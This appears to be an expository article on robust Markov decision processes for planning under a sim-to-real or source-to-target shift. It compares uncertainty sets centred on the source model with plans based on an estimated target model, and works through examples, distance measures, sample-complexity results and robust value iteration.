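# Planning for a changed environment: uncertainty sets around the source model or direct estimation of the target model

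## The problem: a plan made for one environment and used in another

Planning for a changed environment means choosing actions for one environment using a model of another. An engineer may train a robot's controller in a simulator, where trials cost little, and then run it on a machine whose friction, payload or motor strength differs from the simulation. Robotics researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. The problem also arises without a simulator, as when a company has long records from one warehouse but only a week of records from a new one.

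The planner can keep the model of the familiar environment and choose a plan that performs well even in the worst environment within some distance of that model. Alternatively, the planner can gather data in the new environment, estimate how it behaves and plan using that estimate, perhaps with a smaller margin for estimation error. Neither approach is always better, and the reasons are easiest to see in the formal model that both use.

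### Markov decision processes

That model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition kernel, a reward function and a discount factor. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works through an example small enough to solve by hand. It has three states, which we call start, good and bad, and two actions, left and right. From the start, left leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state otherwise; right swaps the two probabilities. From either of the other states, both actions lead back to the start. Each step out of the good state gives a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0.

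The transition kernel is a table that gives the probabilities of the next state for each current state and action. Here it has six rows, one for each combination of the three states and two actions. If p = 0.8, the row for "start, left" gives the good state probability 0.8 and the bad state probability 0.2. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

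The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away for about 0.35. This is equivalent to a 10% chance at every step that the process stops for good. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10 after discounting, which is the largest total any policy can achieve when no single reward exceeds 1.

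A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards under a given model. Suppose a policy reaches the good state from the start with probability q. The process returns to the start after two steps, so the value V at the start satisfies V = γq + γ²V, which gives V = γq/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74q when γ = 0.9. With p = 0.8, always going left has a value of 3.79 and always going right has a value of 0.95. Because value depends on the model, the same policy can have different values under different kernels.

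### Source, target and the distance between them

The source model describes the environment in which the planner trained or has plentiful data. The target model is the true but unknown model of the environment in which the plan will run. Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, define the problem in a way that suits a comparison of methods. Their source and target share states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and differ only in their transition kernels, which describe the dynamics. An example is a robot that has the same destination as before but must now cross a slippery floor. A new destination would change the reward, which is a different problem. (Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards separately and finds them somewhat easier to handle.) With the rewards fixed, the planner lacks only the target kernel to compute the best policy.

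Let p be 0.8 in the source and 0.3 in the target. A planner that uses the source model goes left and expects to earn 3.79, but earns 1.42 in the target. Going right would have earned 3.32 there.

We measure how far apart two probability distributions are by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the row "start, left", the source has (0.8, 0.2) and the target has (0.3, 0.7), so the distance is half of 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.5. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. It also equals one minus their overlap. Here the two rows share 0.3 on the good state and 0.2 on the bad one, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The mismatch between two kernels is the largest distance between their corresponding rows. In the example, the row for "start, right" also differs by 0.5 and the other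 four rows are the same in both kernels, so the mismatch is 0.5.

### Three strategies

**The worst-case plan on a source-centred set.** A planner with little or no target data can draw an uncertainty set around the source model, made up of all kernels whose rows lie within a chosen distance, the radius, of the source's rows. The planner then looks for the policy with the highest value under the least favourable kernel in the set:

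max over policies π of { min over kernels P in the set of V(π, P) }

Suppose that in the three-state example the planner knows the four rows out of the good and bad states and is uncertain only about the two rows out of the start. With p = 0.8 in the source and a radius of 0.1 for those two rows, in the worst case left reaches the good state with probability 0.7 and right reaches it with probability 0.1. Awad and colleagues describe this approach as a popular one for transfer between environments. It gives a lower bound on what the policy will earn in the target, provided the target lies inside the set. According to them, when the environments differ a great deal, only a wide set contains the target, and a plan made for the worst case in a wide set can be very conservative.

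**The plug-in plan on an estimated target model.** A planner with target data can estimate the target kernel and plan as if the estimate were true. The simplest estimate of a transition probability is its observed frequency. If 20 trials of "left" in the target ended in the good state 6 times, the estimated probability is 0.3. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, call the table of observed frequencies the "plug-in" estimate and point out that it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the kernel under which the observed transitions are most probable. The plan makes no allowance for sampling error, so it is in effect a worst-case plan over an uncertainty set of radius zero. In the example, the standard error is about 0.1. Grand-Clément warns that value depends on the kernel's entries in a complicated way, so a policy that does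 well on the estimate may do badly on a kernel close by.

A planner can estimate the target kernel, draw an uncertainty set around the estimate, and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. The radius has to cover the error of the estimate, whereas the radius of a source-centred set has to cover the whole difference between the two environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), which shares its title with Grand-Clément's notes, describes a statistical version of this procedure. The planner uses an observed history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a preset probability, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case performance over that region. For transfer, Awad and colleagues argue that if the estimate is nearer to the target than the source is, a smaller set is enough and the plan can be less pessimistic. But an estimate from a handful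 of transitions can easily be further from the target than a decent simulator is.

Researchers developed the theory of these sets, now called robust Markov decision processes, in the early 2000s. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient algorithm is known, but tractable when the uncertainty set is convex. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, noted that Satia and Lave had confined the transition probabilities to a polytope in 1973 but had not discussed how to construct one. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, built their sets from confidence regions around estimated probabilities and found that planning against them takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Their journal articles appeared in 2005, Iyengar's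 in *Mathematics of Operations Research* and El Ghaoui and Nilim's in *Operations Research*. Both were responding to estimation error, since planners who estimated probabilities from data and ignored the statistical error got policies that could perform much worse than expected. Their confidence regions were therefore what we call estimate-centred sets, and drawing such a set around the model of a different environment is a different use of the method.

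### Value earned and value guaranteed

We can judge a plan by the value it achieves in the target environment or by the value the planner can guarantee before running it. The planner can't compute the achieved value in advance because it depends on the target's unknown transition kernel. The guaranteed value is the plan's lowest value across the models in the uncertainty set, and the planner can compute it from the source model or the estimated target model alone.

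Suppose the source in the three-state example has p = 0.8, the two rows out of the start have a radius of 0.1, and the other four rows are known. Always going left then has a guaranteed value of 3.32, its value when p = 0.7. If the target has p = 0.75, the policy earns 3.55, which is above the guarantee. If the target has p = 0.3, the policy earns 1.42. The guarantee was computed correctly, but it doesn't apply to this target, which lies outside the uncertainty set. With a statistical confidence region, the guarantee holds with high probability, because the region misses the true kernel for only a small share of data sets. The plug-in plan has a predicted value, which is its value under the estimate, but no guarantee.

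The two criteria can rank plans differently. Someone who has to certify a minimum level of performance to a regulator may rightly prefer a plan that will probably earn less. Claiming that the plan will earn more in the target is a poor argument for it, though, and much of the disagreement over worst-case planning comes from confusing a higher guaranteed minimum with higher earnings in the target. Experimental papers sometimes add another score. Awad and colleagues evaluate their robust policies by the worst value over a set centred on the true target, which researchers can compute on a benchmark because the target is known. That score measures how badly a policy could perform if the target itself varied, and it can differ from what the policy earns in the actual target.

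### How much a wrong model can cost

All three strategies plan on a model that is wrong to some degree, so it helps to know how large an error in value an error in the kernel can cause. Suppose one policy runs under two kernels, P and Q, whose rows differ by at most e in total variation. The rewards are the same under both and lie between 0 and 1. Let V_P(s) and V_Q(s) be the policy's values at state s under P and Q, and let D be the largest gap between them at any state.

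The immediate rewards cancel. What remains is the discounted difference in the expected value of the next state s′, and by adding and subtracting the same quantity we can split it:

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ · E_P[V_P(s′) − V_Q(s′)] + γ · (E_P[V_Q(s′)] − E_Q[V_Q(s′)])

The left-hand term on the right of the equals sign is an average of gaps, none larger than D, so it is at most γD. The other term takes the expectation of a single function, V_Q, under two distributions. Moving a share e of the probability can change an expectation by at most e times the range of the function. Values range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γe/(1 − γ). The same reasoning holds with P and Q exchanged. Hence D ≤ γD + γe/(1 − γ), and therefore

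D ≤ γe/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how large values can get, and the other comes from the error recurring at every step.

Reinforcement learning researchers know this result as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. They state it in L1 distance, which is twice total variation, so their version has an extra factor of one half. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the gap is 0.9 for a mismatch of 0.01 and 4.5 for a mismatch of 0.05. Above a mismatch of about 0.11, the bound is no longer useful because it exceeds 10, the largest possible value. In the three-state example, where the mismatch is 0.5, the bound is 45, while the actual gap for the policy that always goes left is 2.37.

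Lobel and Parr explain the looseness. The recursion charges for a fresh error of e at every step, as though the process could go on misplacing probability after it had misplaced all of it. They follow the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least a fraction 1 − e of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − e)^t is left after t steps, and summing over time yields

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

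For γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.10 at a mismatch of 0.05 and 8.18 at 0.5. No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because a two-state example attains this one. Under P, the process stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step. Under Q, it moves with probability e per step to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. The linear formula is still useful for small errors, where it is the best linear approximation to the exact one.

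So far the policy has been the same under both kernels, but a planner also wants to know the loss from choosing the policy on the wrong one. If π* is the best policy for the true kernel and π̂ is the best policy for the model, then π̂ has at least as high a value as π* in the model. The model overestimates the value of π̂ by at most D and underestimates the value of π* by at most D, so the true loss is at most 2D, or 2γe/(1 − γ)² in the linear form.

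Using whichever model is closer to the target is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can lead to the worse plan, because the bound limits the loss from above and does not rank plans. Suppose p is 0.52 in the target, 0.8 in the source and 0.48 in the estimate. The estimate is seven times closer to the target than the source is, yet a planner who trusts it goes right, the wrong choice, and loses about 0.19, while one who trusts the source goes left and loses nothing. An error in the kernel causes a loss only when it changes the decision. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), which proves a version of the bound directly in total variation, takes Lobel and Parr's work as a sign that progress must come from the objective used to train the model, since the bound itself leaves little to gain. This view overlooks how loose the linear form is at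 large mismatches, but it fits the example, where the planner needs a model that leads to the correct choice between left and right.

### The two-route example

An even smaller problem is enough to compare the strategies. A robot has to cross a building by a short route or a long one. The short route gives a reward of 10 if the robot gets through and 0 if it does not. The long route always gives 6 in both environments, and the planner knows this. The robot makes only one decision, so discounting plays no part. The only thing that can differ between the environments is the probability that the robot gets through on the short route.

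| | Short route succeeds in the source | Short route succeeds in the target | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Case B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In case A the source is too pessimistic, as when a simulator puts more obstacles in the corridor than the building has. In case B it is too optimistic. The planner sees the source column but not the target column, though it may be able to estimate the target's success probability if the robot can make a few trips down the short route there. Each 0.1 of success probability adds 1 to the short route's expected value.

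The mismatches are similar in size but run in opposite directions, and total variation measures only their size. In case A, a planner who knows only that the target lies within 0.4 of the source has to allow for a success probability of 0.1 as well as 0.9.

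## Building an uncertainty set around the source model

A planner with little information beyond a source model has to decide which other models to guard against. This means choosing a distance between transition rows, which rows may vary independently, and a radius for the uncertainty set. A poor choice can leave the target model outside the set, or fill the set with models that no real environment would follow.

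### The choice of distance

A robot in a corridor tries to move forward one cell, or 1 metre. In the source it advances with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. In the target the floor is slippery, and with probability 0.1 the robot slides past the next cell and down a stairwell, ending 5 metres from where it started. The transition probabilities for "stay", "advance" and "fall" are (0.2, 0.8, 0) in the source and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) in the target.

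A ball around the source row q contains every row p whose distance from q is at most the radius. Designers mostly use one of four distances:

| Distance of p from q | Definition | Distance of the target row from the source row |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences between p_i and q_i | 0.1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | sum of p_i ln(p_i / q_i) | infinite |
| Chi-squared | sum of (p_i − q_i)² / q_i | infinite |
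| Wasserstein | least total of (probability moved × distance moved) that turns q into p | 0.4 |

The Wasserstein figure comes from moving 0.1 of the probability 4 metres, from the next cell to the foot of the stairs. The two infinite entries come from dividing by the source's probability of a fall, which is zero. No Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball around this source contains the target, however large the radius, because these balls exclude every transition that has probability zero under the source.

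This can make a guarantee wrong without any sign of trouble in the calculation. Suppose the robot's future value is 9 if it stays, 10 if it advances and 0 if it falls. The expected value is 9.8 under the source row and 8.8 under the target row. Within a Kullback-Leibler ball, the worst case is that the robot always stays, so the computed minimum never drops below 9, however large the radius. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains a row that shifts 0.1 from "advance" to "fall", so its minimum is 8.8, the same as the expected value under the target row.

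The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Swapping p and q puts the target row at a distance of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7), about 0.11, so a large enough ball can contain it. Likelihood-based confidence regions use this reversed order, with the observed frequencies as q, so they can include rows with transitions that nobody has observed. They exclude any row that gives probability zero to an observed transition.

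A common repair is to give the missing transitions a small probability in the source. Awad and colleagues use a related constraint, a cap on the ratio of target to source probabilities, which also forces a zero wherever the source has one. Where the two environments may allow different transitions, they first add small pseudocounts to the source row. This works, but the radius then depends on an arbitrary number. If we raise the source's probability of a fall from 0 to 0.001, at the expense of "advance", the target's Kullback-Leibler distance is 0.37 and its chi-squared distance is 9.8. If we raise it to only 0.0001, the distances are 0.60 and about 100. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.37 also allows large changes that nobody was worried about, such as a row in which the robot stays put with probability 0.59, against 0.2 in the source. The smallest total variation ball that includes the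 same target allows a probability of staying put of at most 0.3.

Excluding new transitions is an advantage when the zero probabilities in the source model are reliable. A robot can't pass through a wall, and a tank can't lose more water than it holds. A total variation ball doesn't rule out impossible transitions. With a radius of 0.1, it contains models in which the robot jumps, with probability 0.1, straight to the worst state in the building. The Wasserstein distance weights probability by how far it moves, so a radius of 0.4 permits a probability of at most 0.1 for a slide 4 metres beyond the next cell, and at most 0.01 for one of 40 metres. How well this works depends on the distances chosen between states. Two cells on either side of a wall are close in metres, so moving probability from one to the other uses little of the radius, and the ball includes models in which the robot passes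 through the wall.

Awad and colleagues also consider measuring the distance between two states by the difference in their values. A shift between two states that are equally good for the task then adds nothing to the distance between models, while a shift from a safe state to a disastrous one adds a lot. When they constrain a target estimate to within β of the source by this measure, their bound on the loss is 4γβ/(1 − γ). This is not necessarily tighter than their bounds in total variation, which have a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², because β is now in units of value and can itself be as large as 1/(1 − γ). The target's values are also unknown, so the practical version uses the source's values instead, and the bound gains an extra factor that depends on how inaccurate they are about the differences between states.

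A Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared radius can be converted into a total variation radius, because the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the Kullback-Leibler divergence and at most half the square root of the chi-squared distance. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.02 therefore lies inside a total variation ball of radius 0.1, as does a chi-squared ball of radius 0.04. The reverse conversion fails if the source row contains a zero, so a designer who knows only that the target lies within 0.1 in total variation can't derive a safe Kullback-Leibler radius.

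### Which rows may change together

Besides a ball for each row, the uncertainty set needs a rule for which combinations of rows it includes. The simplest rule is to allow every combination, so that the row for each state-action pair can be any row in its ball, regardless of the rows chosen for other pairs. A set built this way is rectangular by state and action. Awad and colleagues use this rule, with total variation balls, for their source-centred sets.

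A set rectangular by state is more general. It lets the designer link the rows of different actions in the same state, while different states still vary independently. The three-state example has such a link, because one number fixes both rows out of the start (p for left, 1 − p for right). Suppose the set has to stretch from the source's p = 0.8 down to the target's p = 0.3, and so allows any p from 0.3 to 1. If the two rows vary separately, the worst-case probability of reaching the good state is 0.3 for left and 0 for right. The best guaranteed value is then 1.42, from always going left. If the set keeps the link, a planner who tosses a fair coin between left and right reaches the good state with probability 0.5 whatever p is, which guarantees 2.37, so ignoring the link lowers the guarantee by two fifths.

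Links between different states break both kinds of rectangularity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément suggests a quick visual check for a parameter that appears in the transitions out of two different states. A more formal check is to take any two kernels in the set and exchange their rows at one state. If the result can fall outside the set, the set isn't rectangular by state.

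Most physical causes fail this check because they act in every cell at once, as a floor's coefficient of friction does. Suppose a robot pushes a crate across two cells. The first requires grip, and the robot succeeds there with probability p. The second requires the crate to slide, which happens with probability 1 − p. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the chance of crossing both cells is at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A rectangular set also allows a slippery floor in the first cell and a rough floor in the second, which lowers the minimum to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a value no single floor can produce. Designers accept such combinations mainly because rectangular sets keep the planning problem solvable.

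Liu and Xu, in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that sets rectangular by state and action may contain transitions that never happen in reality, and that the resulting policies are conservative. They instead use a structured set, the d-rectangular set, which Goyal and Grand-Clément introduced as r-rectangular. It assumes that every row is a blend of the same d distributions over next states, called factors. A known feature map gives each state and action its blending weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. The designer draws a ball around each factor, and the factors vary independently.

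Suppose, for example, that a clinic's patient will be well, ill or critical next month, and either responds to treatment or relapses. Patients who respond end up in the three states with probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0), and patients who relapse with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). If a treatment in a given state has a 0.7 chance of response, its row in the model is 0.7 times the first distribution plus 0.3 times the second, or (0.59, 0.32, 0.09). The model may have thousands of rows, but only these two distributions are uncertain. If relapses lead to worse outcomes in the target, every patient's outlook worsens in proportion to their chance of relapse.

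The radii determine how much pessimism this removes. With a total variation radius of 0.1 on both factors, the worst-case row moves 0.1 of its probability from "well" to "critical", the same amount that an ordinary ball of radius 0.1 around the row would allow. The structure helps when the designer has reason to let the factors vary by different amounts. If only the relapse factor is uncertain, the same radius moves this row by 0.03. The structure also requires the target to keep the source's feature map and weights, which is a strong assumption. A drug that works less often in the new clinic would violate it, even if what happens to patients who relapse stays the same.

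With data from several sources, the designer can build an uncertainty set without choosing a centre or radius. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, assume that several environments, such as hospitals, share a known feature map but have their own factors. For each feature, their set allows any mixture of the hospitals' factors for that feature, covering both rewards and transitions. The set contains every hospital's own model, so a policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its value in each hospital. Earlier methods built a ball around the average of the sources and, in one case, enlarged it until it contained them all.

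The mixing happens feature by feature, so the set also contains models that match no hospital. With three hospitals and four features, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to take each factor whole from one of the hospitals, and only three of them match a real hospital. Xu and colleagues present this as protection against a broader class of environments, which it may be, but it has the same drawback as rectangular sets. They aim to find a single policy for the hospitals that supplied the data. Using the set for a new hospital requires the further assumption that each of that hospital's factors is a mixture of those already seen. If its patients relapse more severely than patients anywhere else, its model can lie outside the set, which has no radius that could be increased to include it.

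Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define the uncertainty set by varying the weights in a mixture of known dynamics. They assume that the designer knows several complete sets of dynamics, called basis modes, and that the source is a mixture of them with unknown weights, which are learned from source data. The target mixes the same modes with somewhat different weights, and the radius limits how far the weights can move. The set therefore contains no model in which the robot can fall down the stairs unless at least one of the modes allows it.

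Liu and Xu's three-state illustration has two modes, each with weight one half, and a total variation radius of 1/8 on the weights. The rows in the set form a line segment. The smallest total variation ball that covers this segment has radius 0.1 and fills a two-dimensional region around it. Modes of (0.1, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0) reproduce these numbers. The mixture set then runs from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0), while the covering ball also contains (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), which gives probability 0.1 to an outcome with probability zero under both modes. Liu and Xu also give a case where d-rectangular sets must be larger than the mixture sets they cover. They also prove that, for a suitable choice of modes, their construction reduces to an ordinary set rectangular by state and action, so all of the gain comes from knowing good modes.

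The set can still be too pessimistic, because its formal definition allows different weights for different states and actions. If the modes are a rough floor and a slippery one, the set still includes models that are rough in one cell and slippery in another, so the minimum for the crate stays at 0.09. The modes can also be wrong. If the target's floor is oily and behaves like no mixture of the modes, the set excludes it at every radius, much as a Kullback-Leibler ball excludes the fall down the stairs. All of these structures reduce pessimism about foreseen changes by giving up some protection against unforeseen ones.

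### A radius from physical tolerances

Engineers often know from calibration or a manufacturer's data sheet how far a physical quantity can vary. Awad and colleagues show how to turn this tolerance into a radius for the uncertainty set. Suppose the next state is f(s, a, θ) plus random noise, where θ is a physical parameter such as friction, and the noise has the same distribution in both environments. Suppose f is also Lipschitz in θ with constant L, so changing θ moves the next state by at most L times the change in θ. The engineer knows θ to within e.

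Now imagine running both environments from the same state, with the same action and the same noise. The two next states are never more than L × e apart. Pairing the outcomes in this way is one way to move probability from the source's distribution to the target's, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way, so

Wasserstein distance ≤ L × e

On a discrete space, let m be the smallest distance between two different states. Turning one row into the other requires moving a share of probability at least equal to their total variation distance, and every move covers a distance of at least m. Therefore

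total variation distance ≤ L × e / m

For example, a robot brakes from 2 metres per second on a floor whose coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.45 ± 0.05. Its stopping distance is v²/(2gμ), where v is its initial speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Within this range of friction, the distance changes fastest at μ = 0.40, by about 1.27 metres per unit of friction. Multiplying this rate, L, by the friction error, e = 0.05, gives about 0.064 metres. If the states are positions half a metre apart, dividing by that spacing gives a total variation radius of about 0.13.

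On a grid with 10-centimetre spacing, the same robot and floor give a total variation radius of 0.64. With 5-centimetre spacing, the bound exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing. The Wasserstein radius is 6.4 centimetres on every grid. Wasserstein balls therefore suit physical tolerances in a finely divided space, while total variation works only when the cells are large compared with the possible displacement.

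Rounding each landing point to the nearest grid point can break the bound. On a half-metre grid, landing points at 0.249 and 0.251 metres round to 0 and 0.5 metres, so the total variation distance between their two rows is 1. The bound holds if the model instead splits each landing point's probability between the two neighbouring grid points in proportion to nearness, because a small displacement then changes the probabilities only slightly.

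Radii can also differ from row to row. Braking from 1 metre per second instead of 2 cuts L to a quarter, so the half-metre grid needs a radius of only 0.03 for the slower rows. Applying the largest radius everywhere makes the set four times too wide where the robot moves slowly. The set can also be too narrow, because the calculation covers only the parameters that appear in f. The tolerance on μ can cover a worn tyre that changes the friction, but no value of μ describes a loose cable that catches on a door frame.

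### Estimating the mismatch from samples

Without physical bounds, the planner can try to estimate the distance between the environments using samples from the target. Awad and colleagues suggest either estimating the Wasserstein distance directly or estimating the Kullback-Leibler divergence and converting it. On a space with diameter D, the Wasserstein distance is at most D times the square root of half the divergence. This conversion can be very loose. If the estimated divergence is 0.02 and the space is 10 metres across, the radius is 1 metre. The conversion also fails when the target has transitions that the source lacks.

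The obvious estimator of the mismatch compares the observed frequencies in the target with the probabilities in the source. It is biased strongly upward when there are many outcomes. Suppose a row has 100 equally likely outcomes and the target is identical to the source. After 100 samples, some outcomes have occurred two or three times and more than a third have not occurred at all. On average, the total variation distance between the frequencies and the source probabilities is about 0.37, though the true mismatch is zero.

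Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, derived the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. With S possible outcomes and n samples, the simple comparison has an L1 error (twice the error in total variation) on the order of √(S/n), so it needs many more than S samples to be reliable. The best possible estimator has an error on the order of √(S/(n ln n)), so the number of samples it needs grows like S/ln S. The order is the same whether the planner knows the source exactly or only has samples from it.

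Jiao and colleagues' estimator treats each outcome according to how close its observed frequency is to the source probability. If the frequency is clearly higher or lower, the plain difference is accurate. If the two are close, random errors in both directions add to the estimated distance, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Near that corner, they replace the absolute value with a close polynomial approximation that they can estimate without bias. The correction has to use the source probabilities from the start, since they show that no method that estimates the target distribution without using the source, and only then measures the distance between the two, achieves the better rate in the worst case.

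Learning the target distribution itself takes on the order of S samples. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) gives the standard bound on the average L1 error of the observed frequencies, √((S − 1)/n), and shows that no estimator can succeed in general when n is small compared with S. Estimating the distance to the target therefore takes fewer samples than estimating the target itself, but only by a logarithmic factor, which is 4.6 for 100 outcomes and 9.2 for 10,000. Both sample requirements apply to each state-action pair separately.

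A planner who has collected enough samples to measure the mismatch may therefore already have a usable estimate of the target. Suppose again that there are 100 outcomes, and that the planner wants to know the mismatch to within 0.05 in total variation. If the constant in the optimal rate were 1, which is not guaranteed, this would take about 1,400 samples per row. With the same samples, the observed frequencies lie at most 0.13 from the target on average. If the true mismatch is 0.3, a source-centred set needs a radius of about 0.35 to allow for measurement error, while a set centred on the estimate needs a little over 0.13. At a mismatch of 0.1, the two radii are about equal. At 0.02, the source is the better centre, with a radius of about 0.07.

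With only two outcomes, even the logarithmic saving disappears. In the two-route example, the planner measures the mismatch by sending the robot down the short route and counting successes. That count also gives an estimate of the target model. In case A, the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trips, so the estimated mismatch is 0.4. A planner who uses only the mismatch must guard against a success probability of 0.1, even though the same 20 trips nearly rule it out.

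Measuring the mismatch takes few trials in one common situation, when the source always produces the same outcome. The worst case in these results is a source row that spreads its probability evenly. When the source is known, the error formula of Jiao and colleagues depends on how spread out its row is, and if the row has only one outcome, the number of possible outcomes drops out. The total variation distance is then the probability that the target produces a different outcome, and 100 trials measure it with a standard error of at most 0.05, whether there are ten other states or ten thousand. Suppose the target departs from the source's prediction a tenth of the time and scatters evenly over 99 other states. About ten of the 100 trials show a departure, which is enough to put the mismatch near 0.1 but gives almost no information about where the robot goes. The observed frequencies are about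 0.1 away from the target on average, no closer than the source. For nearly deterministic machines with rare and varied faults, a source-centred set sized from a modest number of trials makes sensible use of the data.

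## Computing the worst-case plan

Once the designer has fixed the uncertainty set, the planner has to find the policy whose lowest value over the set is highest. It can't check every combination of policy and kernel, because the set contains infinitely many kernels, and even a problem with 20 states and two actions has about a million policies that always take the same action in the same state. If the set is rectangular, the planner can instead solve a small problem for each state and action and repeat until the values converge.

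### Robust value iteration

The standard method for a known kernel is value iteration, which improves a table of provisional state values pass by pass. The robust version differs only in step 2:

1. Give every state a provisional value of 0.
2. For each state and action, find the row in the uncertainty set under which the next state has the lowest expected provisional value.
3. Multiply that expectation by γ and add the immediate reward. This is the action's worst-case score.
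4. Make each state's new provisional value the highest score among its actions.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values barely change. The policy takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

The three-state example has p = 0.8 in the source, a radius of 0.1 for the two rows out of the start, and γ = 0.9. After one pass, the good state has value 1 and the others 0. On the next pass, left is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 and right is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, so the start gets 0.63. One pass later, the good state rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.63 = 1.57 and the bad state to 0.57. The values settle at 3.32 for the start, 3.98 for the good state and 2.98 for the bad one. The policy goes left, and the start's value matches the guaranteed value we found earlier by hand.

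The values always converge because each pass shrinks the largest possible error. If the provisional values are wrong by at most d, the expectation under any row is wrong by at most d, and so is the lowest expectation. Multiplying by γ reduces this bound to γd, and choosing the best action can't increase it. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error after t passes by γ^t/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, 66 passes bring every value within 0.01 of its limit, and a policy based on these values has a guaranteed value within 0.18 of the best possible. Ordinary value iteration has the same bounds, so the only extra work is in step 2.

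### Finding the worst row in a total variation ball

Suppose an action can lead to three states with values 10, 6 and 0, and their probabilities in the source model are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected value is 6.8. With a total variation radius of 0.2, we get the worst transition row by moving 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected value falls to 4.8.

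No other row in the ball gives a lower expected value. Moving a unit of probability from one state to another lowers the expectation by the difference in their values, and the radius limits the total amount moved. The expectation therefore falls most when probability moves from the highest-valued state to the lowest-valued one. If the radius exceeds the probability of the best state, the planner moves all of that state's probability and continues with the next best. With a radius of 0.6, it moves all 0.5 from the state worth 10 and another 0.1 from the state worth 6, which leaves an expected value of 1.2.

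Shi and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which follows from a result of Iyengar's and replaces the search over rows with a search over one number, α:

lowest expectation = max over α of { E[min(V, α)] − σ(α − lowest V) }

Here σ is the radius, the expectation uses the source's probabilities, and α runs from the lowest state value to the highest. With σ = 0.2, the maximum is at α = 10, where the formula gives 6.8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.8. With σ = 0.6, the maximum is at α = 6, the value of the state where the transfer of probability stops.

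The chi-squared ball has a similar formula, but the penalty is the square root of the product of σ and the variance of the capped values. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.16 fits inside the total variation ball of radius 0.2. In the example, it lowers the expectation to 5.27, and the worst row is roughly (0.33, 0.33, 0.34).

### Why the rows must vary independently

Step 2 picks a worst row for each state and action separately. If the set is rectangular, the kernel formed from these rows is also in the set. A single model therefore attains every minimum, and the computed value is the true worst case. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, also works for robust problems with rectangular sets.

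If the set links rows in different states, step 2 can combine rows that no single model contains. For the crate on two cells, it would return a 0.09 chance of crossing, when the true minimum is 0.21. The result is still a valid lower bound, because it is the answer for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. A planner who can accept the extra pessimism can therefore still run the algorithm.

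Computing the exact answer for linked rows is much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in the 2013 journal version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets. A standard logic problem shows why. A formula has yes-or-no variables and m clauses, each listing three conditions on different variables. Deciding whether any assignment of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause is NP-hard.

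The corresponding decision process has one unknown number between 0 and 1 for each variable. The process starts by moving to one of the m clauses at random. Each clause has three states, one for each condition, and the process gets past each state with the probability that the condition fails. If it gets past all three it earns 1, and otherwise it earns 0. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the matching numbers stop every run before it earns the reward, so the lowest expected reward is 0. If no assignment does, the lowest expected reward is at least 1/m before discounting, because the expected reward is linear in each number taken separately, so some combination of zeros and ones attains the minimum, and every such combination violates a clause. A method for computing the lowest expected reward would therefore also solve the puzzle.

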